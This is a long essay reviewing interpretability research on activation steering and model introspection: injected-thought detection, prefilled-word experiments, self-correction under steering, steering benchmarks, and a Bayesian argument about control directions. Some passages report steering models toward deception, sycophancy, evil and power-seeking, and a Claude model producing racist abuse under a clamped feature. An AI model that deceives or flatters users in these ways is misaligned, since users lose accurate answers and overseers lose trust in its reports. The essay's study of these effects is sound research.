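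Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, designed experiments that could catch a model making things up. Anthropic first reported them in October 2025, in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes adding a known direction to the model's activations and checking whether its reports change accordingly. He got a direction for each of 50 words by recording the activations for "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracting the average for 100 other words. Most of the 50, such as "bread", "denim" and "trumpets", are as arbitrary as a bridge, though the list also includes "secrecy".

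In the first experiment, he told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own text. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought.

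The injection might just make the model more likely to answer yes. To check this, Lindsey injected the same directions while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) ran a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and concluded that a general shift towards "yes" confounds this kind of question in small models.

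In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting any thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The direction was shaping what the model wrote, but the model's report was still wrong. In another case, it started to deny having an unusual thought, wrote "amphitheaters" partway through, and then changed its answer.

When the model does detect something, it often can't identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying its content. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gave models three possible answers: no intervention, a change to the input, or a change to the activations. Models cannot reliably distinguish the last two,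 according to a survey of this work in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). We would expect this if adding a direction affects the later layers much as a mention in the prompt would.

The reports are therefore a poor guide to motives. To tell whether an injected direction is a motive, a model would need to detect what the direction represents and what the rest of the network does with it. At present, models mostly detect that something is unusual. Opus 4.1 described no wish for anything when Lindsey injected "secrecy" or "dust". For "secrecy", it reported a possible thought about concealment or privacy and raised the possibility that it was just reflecting on the task. For "dust", it reported a sense of dust.

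A model's silence isn't reliable evidence either, because a direction can strongly influence a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered models into what it calls a pain state, which changed their behaviour. Simple classifiers could still detect the state at the point where the models formed their answers, and the models could be trained to name it without error. Yet none of the ways of asking that the paper tried produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

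### Claiming a planted word

In the most relevant of his experiments, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Before it could answer, he filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its response, a technique called prefilling. He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Normally the model correctly replied that it was an accident.

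He then repeated the exchange, but added the direction for the prefilled word while the model processed the original sentence. The model now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In the "bread" example, the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it, though in another case it confidently gave a plausible reason.

Lindsey ran this on 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Adding the direction for a different random word didn't have the same effect, so the disturbance itself was not responsible. Adding the right direction after the prefilled word, during the question about whether it was an accident, didn't work either. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so the direction hadn't replaced it. The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and in Opus 4.1 it was largest when the direction was added a little over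 halfway through the layers. Adding the direction about two thirds of the way through, where injected thoughts were easiest to detect, had no such effect.

Lindsey interprets this as a real but narrow form of introspection. The model appears to compare the word in its answer with activity from before the answer, which encodes what it was about to output. A report based on this comparison is better grounded than a guess based on the conversation's text.

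The experiment shows that a model's claim that it meant to say something is weak evidence of what it values. Nobody thinks that Claude Opus 4.1 values bread. Lindsey picked the word at random and wrote it himself, yet adding its direction beforehand was enough to make the model say it had meant to write "bread". Even if this gave the model a real intention to say the word, and so made its claim true, a researcher can easily create such an intention with any noun, and it needn't have anything to do with what the model cares about.

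G. and Lindsey (2026) later found, in *From Simulation to Enaction*, that chat models largely settle on the topic of an answer before writing its first word, while models without chat training do not. An intention in this sense is an early choice of topic. Chat models are also more certain about each next word when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. They can state whether someone has prefilled their answer, but they do so through a different mechanism from the one that makes them more certain. The "bread" result suggests that a model may claim a topic as its own even when a researcher has imposed it.

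### Correcting course under steering

We can watch whether a model follows the steering instead of asking it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five open models with features unrelated to the question. In one example, the question was how to calculate a probability and the feature was for positions of the human body. Llama-3.3-70B began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a much better explanation of probability. The steering stayed on throughout, and the second attempt still contained an irrelevant reference to a law of optics.

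Steered models rarely start an answer over. The researchers used 38 questions that asked for an explanation, and set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model openly started over, and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4 per cent of nearly 4,900 answers. In about half of those cases, or 3.8 per cent of all answers, the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1 per cent of answers. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 trials.

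When a steered model corrects an off-topic answer, it may simply be responding to the text it has already written. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by taking the beginnings of steered answers that the model had later corrected and prefilling them into the same model without steering. The unsteered model started over in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. About 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. The model can therefore detect the problem from the text alone, without special access to its activations, so its corrections need not mean that it recognised the topic as foreign and resisted it.

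The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored the relevance of three kinds of continuation, all under steering. With no text to build on, continuations averaged 8.7. When the model continued from on-topic text of the same length as its corrected passage, they averaged 30.4. The model's own corrected passages averaged 54.5. Having relevant text to continue from accounts for about half the improvement. The rest might come from internal processes that counteract the steering, or the model's particular wording might help more than ordinary on-topic text.

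McKenzie and colleagues found some evidence for an internal contribution. They identified 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers that didn't. Clamping all of them at zero reduced the rate of successful corrections from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while clamping random features with similar activity did not reduce it. But the features are a mixed set, and some seem to concern the structure of a conversation more than its topic. The researchers don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

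Something in Llama-3.3-70B evidently favours returning to the question, at least in this loose sense. After steering has spoiled its first attempt, the model sometimes reaches a proper answer by a second route, which is one sign of a value component. The resistance may therefore be better evidence about what the model values than the steering is, though it is evidence about answering questions, not about body positions. It is also weak evidence, because some restarts could be little more than a learned way of writing. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate of restarts from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, and a smaller model trained on examples of self-correction restarted more often without getting better at self-correction.

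### When a model condemns its own output

Claude 3 Sonnet disavowed its own output most dramatically when the hatred feature was set to 20 times its maximum. It alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for writing it. It called the abuse hate speech "from a deplorable bot" and wrote that it should itself be eliminated from the internet. Templeton and colleagues found this unnerving, partly because it suggested to them "an internal conflict of sorts". They had forced the model to do something its training had taught it to resist strongly.

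The later result on self-correction suggests how this could happen without the model detecting an internal conflict. After writing the abuse, the model has to continue a text that contains it, and its training would lead it to condemn such a text whoever had written it. The clamp may also have shaped the condemnation. A feature for hatred is active whatever the target, so clamping it to 20 times its maximum might turn even an apology into hatred of the model itself. That would explain why the model called for its own elimination instead of just apologizing. This is only a guess, but the possibility means we can't assume that even the wording of the disavowal was independent of the steering.

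The episode is still informative, because the condemnation fits what Anthropic trained the model to do and persisted under very strong steering in the other direction. If the model has a value component that opposes racist abuse, this is roughly what we would expect. The conclusion that the abuse was not the model's own motive also seems right, but we believe it mainly because of what we know about the model's training and unsteered behaviour, and the disavowal adds little.

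Disowning a motive doesn't make it any less of a motive. A smoker who is trying to quit may hate her craving and still buy cigarettes because of it. If a network has many partial goals, as shard theory holds, one goal could well lead the model to produce text that it then disowns because of another. A model can also accept an imposed topic without caring about it, as happened with "bread". Disavowals would distinguish topics from motives only if models disowned topics more often than motives under steering of similar strength.

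McKenzie and colleagues can't tell us whether they do. They removed abstract features from their pool because it is harder to judge when a model has strayed off topic towards something abstract, and they list steering with honesty or with harmful content as open questions. Even if a model resisted honesty less often than body positions, that might be because an honest explanation of probability is still on topic, so the model would have nothing to correct.

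## Steering topics, styles, languages and people

Besides bridges and body positions, researchers have tried to steer models towards many other targets, including weddings, Chinese, cooking, the sea, Google, double spacing and Albert Einstein. A pair of short prompts is enough for some of these, but others are still hard to steer towards with the usual methods.

### Love and weddings

Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition with two examples from GPT-2-XL. In the first, they added five times the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" at layer 6, which turned an insult into a declaration of love. In the second, they added four times the difference between the activations for "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly" at layer 20, which turned a conversation between friends into one about an episode of a programme called *Wedding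 Season*. The two cases differ only in the prompts, the layer and the strength.

Turner and colleagues measured steering towards weddings by subtracting the model's activations for a space from its activations for the word "weddings" and adding the result during generation. Steering with the phrase "I talk about weddings constantly" also worked, but that phrase might seem to give the model a habit or an enthusiasm as well as a subject. With the single word, at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of 200 completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. The opening words, "I went up to my friend and said", probably helped, because they could easily lead to news of a wedding.

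To check whether steering towards weddings damaged the model's other abilities, the researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. They took 300,000 web documents, half of which contained at least one wedding word such as "bride" or "honeymoon", and compared GPT-2-XL's perplexity on them with and without the wedding direction. The more wedding words a document contained, the more steering lowered the perplexity. On unrelated documents, perplexity stayed about the same.

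In a smaller test, Turner's group compared adding the direction with putting the word "weddings" in front of sentences from two GPT-4 essays, one about the wedding industry and one about shipping. On the wedding sentences, steering reduced perplexity to 0.875 of its normal value and the extra word reduced it to 0.890. On the shipping sentences, steering left perplexity at 0.994 of normal, but the extra word raised it to 1.132. Adding a direction is therefore somewhat different from adding a word to the prompt, although "weddings" is out of place before a sentence about shipping, and a more natural prompt might raise perplexity less.

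Between layers 10 and 17, the direction made wedding sentences easier to predict without affecting shipping sentences. Before layer 9, it also made shipping sentences harder to predict. Steering produced the most wedding words at layer 6, which is in the range where it makes unrelated text somewhat harder to predict.

The group also published its failures. In about an hour of trying, it could not find a direction that made GPT-2-XL write in French. Subtracting "My name is" from "Je m'appelle" produced English sentences in which an "appelle" was a kind of horse. The group also failed to make the model follow the word "goose" with a particular noise. Some emotion directions failed too. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same two words in lower case had little effect, even though that direction was not especially small. "Love" on its own, without subtracting "Hate", produced text that was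 not very loving. The group chose the best of three attempts for its published demonstrations, so they look a little better than typical results.

### Changing the language

Later researchers were more successful at steering languages. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) tested the three sparse autoencoder features at each layer whose activity differed most between languages, and reported the best result. When the target was Chinese, an automatic classifier identified 97.8 per cent of the output as Chinese. Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model trained to follow instructions, did worse when the researchers told it which language to use. Steering in the early layers had little effect.

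A language classifier would also label fluent nonsense in Chinese as Chinese, so the researchers used a second model to score how similar two texts are in meaning, even across languages. Steered text was often about as close in meaning to the original as two separate English answers to the same prompt are to each other. The 97.8 per cent figure comes from the best of three features, and someone who had to choose one feature in advance would probably do worse.

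*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that switching a model's language by adding a language direction at every token makes the model worse at predicting text in other languages. It instead adds the direction only at tokens where features for the old language are active, so a switch from French to Japanese doesn't steer tokens in a third language. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English text represent other languages poorly and give brittle directions, so it trains them on many languages. *LangFIR* (2026) looks for a language's features using text in one language at a time.

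These results suggest why the 2023 attempt failed. "Je m'appelle" and "My name is" differ in language, but the model seems to have responded to the particular phrase. Averaging over many texts would mostly remove such unintended differences. GPT-2-XL was also trained mostly on English, so it may have had little French for steering to bring out.

People are unlikely to mistake this kind of steering for a change of motive. When a model is steered into Chinese, its output means roughly what it would have meant in English. Yet a few features can control almost all of the output, at least as measured by the classifier.

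### Five hundred ordinary concepts

Successful demonstrations can mislead readers about how often steering works. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 500 concepts at a time, at two layers in each of two instruction-trained Gemma models. They sampled the concepts from the labels of published sparse autoencoder features and used the Golden Gate Bridge to illustrate the procedure.

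For each concept, they gave the steered model ten everyday instructions chosen without regard to the concept. A judge model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is three divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so an otherwise perfect answer that never mentions the concept gets zero, as does a string of wedding words that ignores the instruction. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and reported results for the other half.

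| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from examples | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.098 |

Prompting easily outperformed the other methods, using prompts that another language model had written for each concept. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than plain subtraction, the method used to find most of the directions in this field. They averaged 0.165, which could mean that one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, did much better. It also adds a single direction, but the researchers train that direction to detect the concept and to make example texts about it more likely.

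In a separate test of detection, the probes, which are simple classifiers, ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94 per cent of the time, but their directions were almost useless for steering. Billa's study found the same gap between detecting a concept and steering with it.

Wu and colleagues suggested that the low score for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect faulty labels. The labels came from an automatic pipeline that tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas. If a feature has the wrong label, clamping it could work well and still score zero, because the judge would be checking for a different concept.

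### Better features and better labels

Much of the later work was on picking better features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by how they affect the model's output, not just by which texts activate them. This nearly tripled the AxBench score for sparse autoencoders. At layer 31 they scored highest among the methods that edit activations, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7 per cent of the best method's score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) used a different selection rule and improved results on three models, with the largest relative gain on the smallest.

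A filter also discards features, so the higher average covers fewer concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by measuring scores with different shares of the concepts kept. Its own filter combines a description of what activates a feature with a description of what the feature does to the output. On Gemma-2-2B, this filter scored 23.2 per cent higher than no filter and 30.5 per cent higher than the older output filter, which implies that the older filter did about 6 per cent worse than no filter. The older filter's earlier success came from layers that AxBench used in the larger Gemma-2-9B, so filters may not carry over well from one model to another.

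Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on the labels instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag each post by subject, and looked for features active on most posts with a given tag and on few others. The subjects included cooking, law, chemistry and sports. They then clamped these features in Gemma-2-9B and scored the results with the AxBench judge.

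On several forums, steering now did about as well as LoRA. A random sample of 100 features with the old labels scored about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, so better labels and better-chosen features seem to account for the improvement. The new concepts were also easier, since the researchers kept only tags with at least 50 posts, and prompting also scored higher on them. Prompting still did better overall, but steering nearly matched it on the judge's score for including the concept. The steered model mostly wrote about the right subject but gave worse answers, which is why Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage. They also found that the judge gave a concept score of zero to some answers that plainly included the concept, so its scores understate how well some steering works.

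Their most surprising result was that filtering features by their effect on output hardly mattered. Features matched to tags only by activity steered nearly as well. So for common subjects, a feature that reliably detects a subject will often also make the model write about it.

### Styles and named entities

AxBench took its subjects from autoencoder labels and tested each model at only two layers. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 hand-written concepts, from an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge to outright evil, and searched for the best layer and strength for each. GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposite prompts per concept. The researchers ran each pair on 100 questions and averaged the 500 differences. A smaller Gemma model rated the steered answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they expressed the concept and for coherence, and the final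 score is the average of the two ratings.

| Target | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sea and ships | 74.4 | 90.8 | 83.5 |
| Google | 77.3 | 90.3 | 78.6 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 61.4 | 81.9 | 66.1 |
| Professional tone | 92.9 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Hedging | 89.1 | 91.3 | 90.3 |
| Humour | 76.3 | 86.6 | 77.5 |
| Sycophancy | 64.0 | 84.8 | 67.6 |
| Evil | 55.3 | 79.8 | 59.9 |

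A fluent answer with no trace of the concept would score about 50, so the 55.3 for evil could mean that steering had very little effect. Professional tone scores high because chat models already write that way and need little steering. The researchers also reported the best score from the search, measured on the same questions that guided it, so every concept's score is somewhat inflated.

Even so, targets that sound like motives have no advantage in the table. On all three models, steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge worked slightly better than steering towards evil. The targets divide fairly naturally into ten subjects and entities, such as cooking, economics and Google, and ten styles and traits, such as humour, apathy and sycophancy. On the three models, in the order of the table, the subjects and entities average 74.5, 88.6 and 78.3, and the styles and traits average 74.7, 85.9 and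 77.8. The comparison with prompting is similarly mixed. On Gemma 3 27B, the average prompt beat steering for the bridge (86.1 to 81.9) and evil (85.6 to 79.8), but steering beat the average prompt for sycophancy (84.8 to 77.6).

Robertson and colleagues explain the differences between concepts without mentioning motives. They build on Braun's finding that steering is less reliable when the activation differences averaged into a steering vector point in different directions. For some concepts, the direction changes with the question. Mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge while solving an arithmetic problem may require a different change in the activations from mentioning it in advice about a breakup, and an average of the two may suit neither. Concepts whose direction varied more with the question tended to have lower best scores, with a correlation of −0.46. That leaves most of the variation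 in scores unexplained, but the direction varied fairly widely for both the bridge and evil.

Results could also depend heavily on the choice of layer. On Gemma 2 2B, the best layers for the bridge were 24 and 25, near the end of the network. When the researchers searched only layers that had looked promising beforehand, the best they found was layer 13 or 20, with scores of 46 to 48, compared with 53 to 59 for the full search. Researchers who used one layer for everything could easily have concluded that the model had no usable bridge direction.

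### Personality traits and public figures

The clearest evidence that kinds of target differ comes from a study that did use a single layer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours in five categories. They computed each direction from five prompts that called for the behaviour and five that called for its opposite or something neutral, with 20 questions for each prompt. For comparison, they also prompted the same model to adopt each behaviour.

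| Kind of target | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and come from GPT-4.1, which judged each answer by a rubric specific to that behaviour. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4.1 gave each one, and left out refusals. They scored coherence and relevance separately, so a high score in the table can go with a rather poor answer. Across all behaviours, steering cut coherence from about 88 to 49.3 and relevance to 44.0, roughly half of what prompting achieved.

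The fifth category, style and format, had mixed results. Steering worked well for double spacing but often scored below prompting for writing in capitals. In an informal experiment, Makwana successfully steered a small Qwen model to write in capitals, so the weaker results could be due to the model or the method.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. They say a direction for Marie Curie changes how the model speaks without bringing up the facts of her life. They go further and suggest that misaligned behaviours like deception and power-seeking are something like "primitive" drives in the model. If they were right, the table would be evidence that steering works best on a model's motives.

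The categories don't match motives closely enough for that. Among the misalignment behaviours, steering gained most on hallucination, where it beat prompting by over 60 points, but hallucination doesn't require a motive to deceive. Persona archetypes as a group did worse than neuroticism and the other personality traits, even though they include vegan advocates and religious people, who are defined largely by their values. The ranking also changed within the study. When Bas and Novak compared steering strengths, archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. Only public figures came last both times.

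A literal lack of knowledge can't fully explain the result either. The same Llama model scored 89.1 on public figures when a prompt told it whom to play, so it had enough information about Marie Curie to get a high score from the judge. The added direction may not have retrieved that information. Averaging over 20 different questions tends to keep what the answers have in common, such as a serious manner, and lose the facts specific to each one. With a prompt, the model can attend to the name "Marie Curie" at every word. Steering at a different layer might also have helped, as it did with the bridge, and Bas and Novak acknowledge that layer 15 may not suit every behaviour.

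The judge's criterion probably matters as well. A few anxious sentences can satisfy a rubric for neuroticism, perhaps even in a rambling answer. Playing Marie Curie requires her manner of speaking, expertise and biography together, which is hard to do in text that has lost half its coherence. The rubric can't explain the gap by itself, because the prompted model met the same standard. But it could make the same amount of damage lower the score slightly for one target and greatly for another. Bas and Novak raise a related worry, that the judge may reward caricatures over subtle portrayals.

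Scores can also depend on which model is the judge. When Robertson and colleagues gave the same steered answers to three judge models, the average score for expressing the concept was 59.2 with one and 40.1 with another. The judges mostly agreed on which settings worked better, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies.

Named entities may have done so much better in Robertson and colleagues' study partly because the criterion was easier. Under their rubric for Google, the model only had to keep bringing up Google's products, whereas Bas and Novak's model had to imitate Albert Einstein. The two studies also differ in their models, judges and choice of layers, so we can't yet say how much of the gap in results comes from the task. One could find out by steering a single model towards Einstein and scoring the same answers twice, once for how often they mention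 him and once for how well they imitate him.

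## What success with arbitrary concepts does to the case for values

A researcher who has steered a model towards kindness may find that she can steer it towards Google or the sea just as easily. That should make her less confident that the kindness result revealed a value, but it's easy to misjudge by how much. The argument goes like this:

1. Directions for bridges, weddings and other control concepts steer models about as successfully as directions for kindness or honesty.
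2. The control directions succeed although the model has no value component that favours bridges or weddings.
3. If the model had no value component for kindness, the kindness direction would still succeed about as often as the control directions do.
4. A result that is about as likely without a value component as with one is weak evidence for a value component.

If all four premises hold, success with the kindness direction is weak evidence that the model values kindness.

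Success rates vary a lot between studies, but steering toward targets that sound like motives does not consistently work more often than steering toward topics or styles, so we can accept the first premise for now.

The second premise is an assumption, since nobody has shown that language models place no value on bridges, but it seems safe. Developers don't reward models for favouring bridges, and the arithmetic of adding a direction explains the talk about bridges without any goal. The argument also holds if a few of the controls do involve values. Suppose the overall success rate for control directions is 80 per cent, but one in ten control directions acts through an undetected value component and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The rest then succeed 79 per cent of the time, almost the same as the overall rate. The premise would be seriously wrong only if models valued a large share of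 everything they can write about, and then finding one more value would tell us little.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because kindness is a way of treating people rather than a subject like a bridge, and a model might have to care about kindness to write kindly. But a language model can probably represent kindness and write kindly without favouring it, since it had to learn to continue both the kind and the cruel letters in its training text. A style such as humour or a professional tone is still a fairer control than a bridge, because a style, like kindness, has to show in the whole answer and not just in a few nouns.

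### How much one success is worth

The fourth premise is a piece of probability theory. Write V for the claim that a direction acts through a value component, and S for the observation that steering with it succeeds. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of V after a success:

P(V | S) = P(S | V) P(V) / [P(S | V) P(V) + P(S | not V) P(not V)]

Suppose a researcher initially gives V a probability of 20 per cent, and thinks that a direction that acts through a value component would succeed 90 per cent of the time. Out of 100 directions like hers, she would expect 20 to act through a value component and 18 of those to succeed. Her probability for V after a success should depend on how many of the other 80 also succeed.

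| Success rate without a value component | Successes with one | Successes without one | Probability of a value component after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 | 64 | 22% |
| 50% | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| 10% | 18 | 8 | 69% |

If she had assumed that steering rarely works without a value component, her success would have raised her confidence that the direction has one from 20 to 69 per cent. Once she learns that steering works for four in five control directions, and accepts that rate for directions like hers, the same success raises her confidence only to 22 per cent.

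The numbers are invented. Control directions give an estimate of how often steering succeeds without a value component, but the success rate with one would be very hard to measure, because nobody has a collection of directions known to act through a value component. That rate can't be higher than 100 per cent, though, which limits what a success can show. With a control rate of 80 per cent, a success would raise the researcher's confidence that a direction acts through a value component to only 24 per cent, even if such directions always succeeded.

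Poor steering results don't rescue the motivational reading, because only the ratio between the success rates with and without a value component matters. The usual methods did badly on most ordinary concepts in the AxBench benchmark, but that would make success with kindness more impressive only if value components made success much more common. If directions succeed 30 per cent of the time with a value component and 25 per cent without one, a success raises the probability that one is present only from 20 to 23 per cent.

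Failure to steer can be more informative than success when nearly all directions steer, because failure is then the more surprising result. If steering works for 90 per cent of the 20 directions with a value component and 80 per cent of the other 80, two of the 20 fail and so do 16 of the 80. A failure therefore lowers the probability that a direction has a value component from 20 to 11 per cent.

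### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who train probes met a similar problem some years earlier. If a probe can predict a word's part of speech from a model's activations, the activations may encode parts of speech, or the probe may simply have learned the task from its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way of telling these apart. (Hewitt is the computer scientist who later built the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis.)

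Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 that the real task used. A word might be tagged as an adverb or a plural noun, and it kept that tag wherever it appeared. Nothing in the language connects a word to its random tag, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

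They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, which used random tags. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Accuracy on the real task barely separates the two probes, but their selectivities, 26.0 and 4.5, suggest that the more flexible probe could have got most of its score by memorising. On a harder task, finding which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, the flexible probe scored higher on the control task than on the real one.

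Controls also changed the conclusion about the model. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and earlier researchers had taken this as a sign that the first layer represents them better. But the probe was 5.4 points more selective on the second layer. The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes individual words easier to identify.

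*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for a probe's accuracy. Researchers have also extended the method from reading activations to editing them. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared ways of finding a direction that controls a grammatical choice, such as whether "he" or "she" comes next. They edited the activations along each direction and measured how far the odds moved towards the other word. For the control, they kept the sentences but replaced the right answers with arbitrary ones, so "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give".

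On Pythia-1B, the best method scored 10.74 and a direction from a linear probe scored 3.66, where the scores are logarithms of the change in the odds. After the researchers subtracted the effect on the arbitrary words, the first method scored 3.34 and the probe direction scored 4.24. The first method had trained its direction to produce whatever output the researchers asked for, so it also did well with "dog" and "give". Much of its original lead therefore came from the training, which makes that lead weaker evidence about how the model handles gender.

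### Where bridges differ from random tags

The lesson also applies to steering, though its details don't carry over as well. Success with a kindness direction should count as evidence about the model's values only to the extent that it exceeds success with a control.

A successful control means something different for steering than for probing. When a probe scores well on random tags, which are made up, it shows that the method can get a high score where there was nothing to find. The model does represent a bridge, which is presumably why the bridge direction works. Success there shows that a representation of a subject is enough to change behaviour, whether or not the model favours anything. The closer match for a random tag is a random direction, which addresses a different doubt about a steering result than the bridge direction does.

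Hewitt and Liang also knew that their tags meant nothing, because they had chosen them at random. When we steer with bridges as a control, we have no such guarantee and rely on background knowledge to say that the model has no attitude to bridges worth mentioning.

Selectivity is the difference between the success rates of a value direction and its controls, but how much a success should change our beliefs depends on the ratio of those rates. A kindness direction that succeeds 90 per cent of the time against 80 for controls has a selectivity of 10 points, and so does one that succeeds 12 per cent of the time against 2. If we start out 20 per cent confident that the model values kindness, a success raises our confidence to 22 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second.

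Even for probes, the choice of control is disputed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the control task that gives each word a random tag. In English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task only memorises, and the task doesn't much resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that scored about 74 per cent on random tags, although other tests suggested that it had little capacity to learn the task on its own. The paper considers the possibility that the activations hold the information the control task needs, even though the tags are random. If so, a high control score may not be due to the probe's own capacity to learn.

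A control is most useful when it shares the feature that a sceptic thinks explains the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) illustrates this. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve a problem when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state is. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. A probe that beats this second control must be detecting more than position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it.

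The sceptic attributes the effect of steering with a value to the subject that the direction brings up. A direction for bridges is a rather loose control for honesty, since it brings up a different subject. A tighter control would bring up honesty without favouring it, for instance a direction computed from encyclopedia articles and court reports about honesty. If this moved the model's behaviour as far as a direction computed from honest answers, it would be hard to attribute the effect to a value.

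### If any influence is a shard

A shard theorist can deny that the bridge direction works without a value component. The Alignment Forum's page on *shard theory* describes shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations in neural networks". A bridge feature fits this description, as it fit Turner's loose definition of wanting, so the control did involve a shard.

If every feature with some effect on the output is a shard, then steering does act on shards. But we would already know that the network had a kindness shard once we knew that it could write about kindness and that the feature affected its output. The steering experiment would give no evidence of the marks of a value component, such as finding another route to a kind outcome.

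The theory can set a stricter condition, based on a computation's training history. In CHAI's summary, reinforcement events form shards, and the Alignment Forum page adds that a reinforced shard becomes more likely to activate again in similar situations. A tendency to be kind that grew because raters rewarded kind answers would meet this condition, but a bridge feature that formed as the model learned to predict web pages might not. Training on web pages also strengthens whatever computations predict the next word, so the distinction isn't perfectly clear. A steering experiment can't show where a feature came from. That would require comparing the model before and after the reward-based training.

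The shard theorist might do better to say that shards vary in importance, and that the network has thousands of trivial ones, including one for mentioning bridges, and a few that matter. That may well be true. The interesting claim would then be that kindness is one of the few that matter, and ease of steering can't establish that if the trivial shards are just as easy to steer.

### Mentioning a bridge and paying for one

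When steering makes a model mention weddings in nine answers out of ten, we still don't know how easily steering could make it give something up for the sake of a wedding. The success rate for wedding words is therefore the wrong comparison when a researcher shows that a steered model accepts a worse deal in order to be kind.

This objection is correct. S has to be the same kind of outcome in both places in the formula, so a control is relevant only if the researcher scores it in the same way as the direction under study. To match a kind choice that requires a sacrifice, she might steer a model with the bridge direction and have it book a hotel for a user who wants to save money. The model would choose between a cheap hotel and one that costs twice as much but has a view of the bridge. If bridge-steered models book the expensive hotel as often as kindness-steered models make the kind choice,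 then choices that require a sacrifice are also weak evidence for a value component. If they hardly ever do, the kindness result becomes much stronger evidence. We can't work out which of these would happen from the wedding words.

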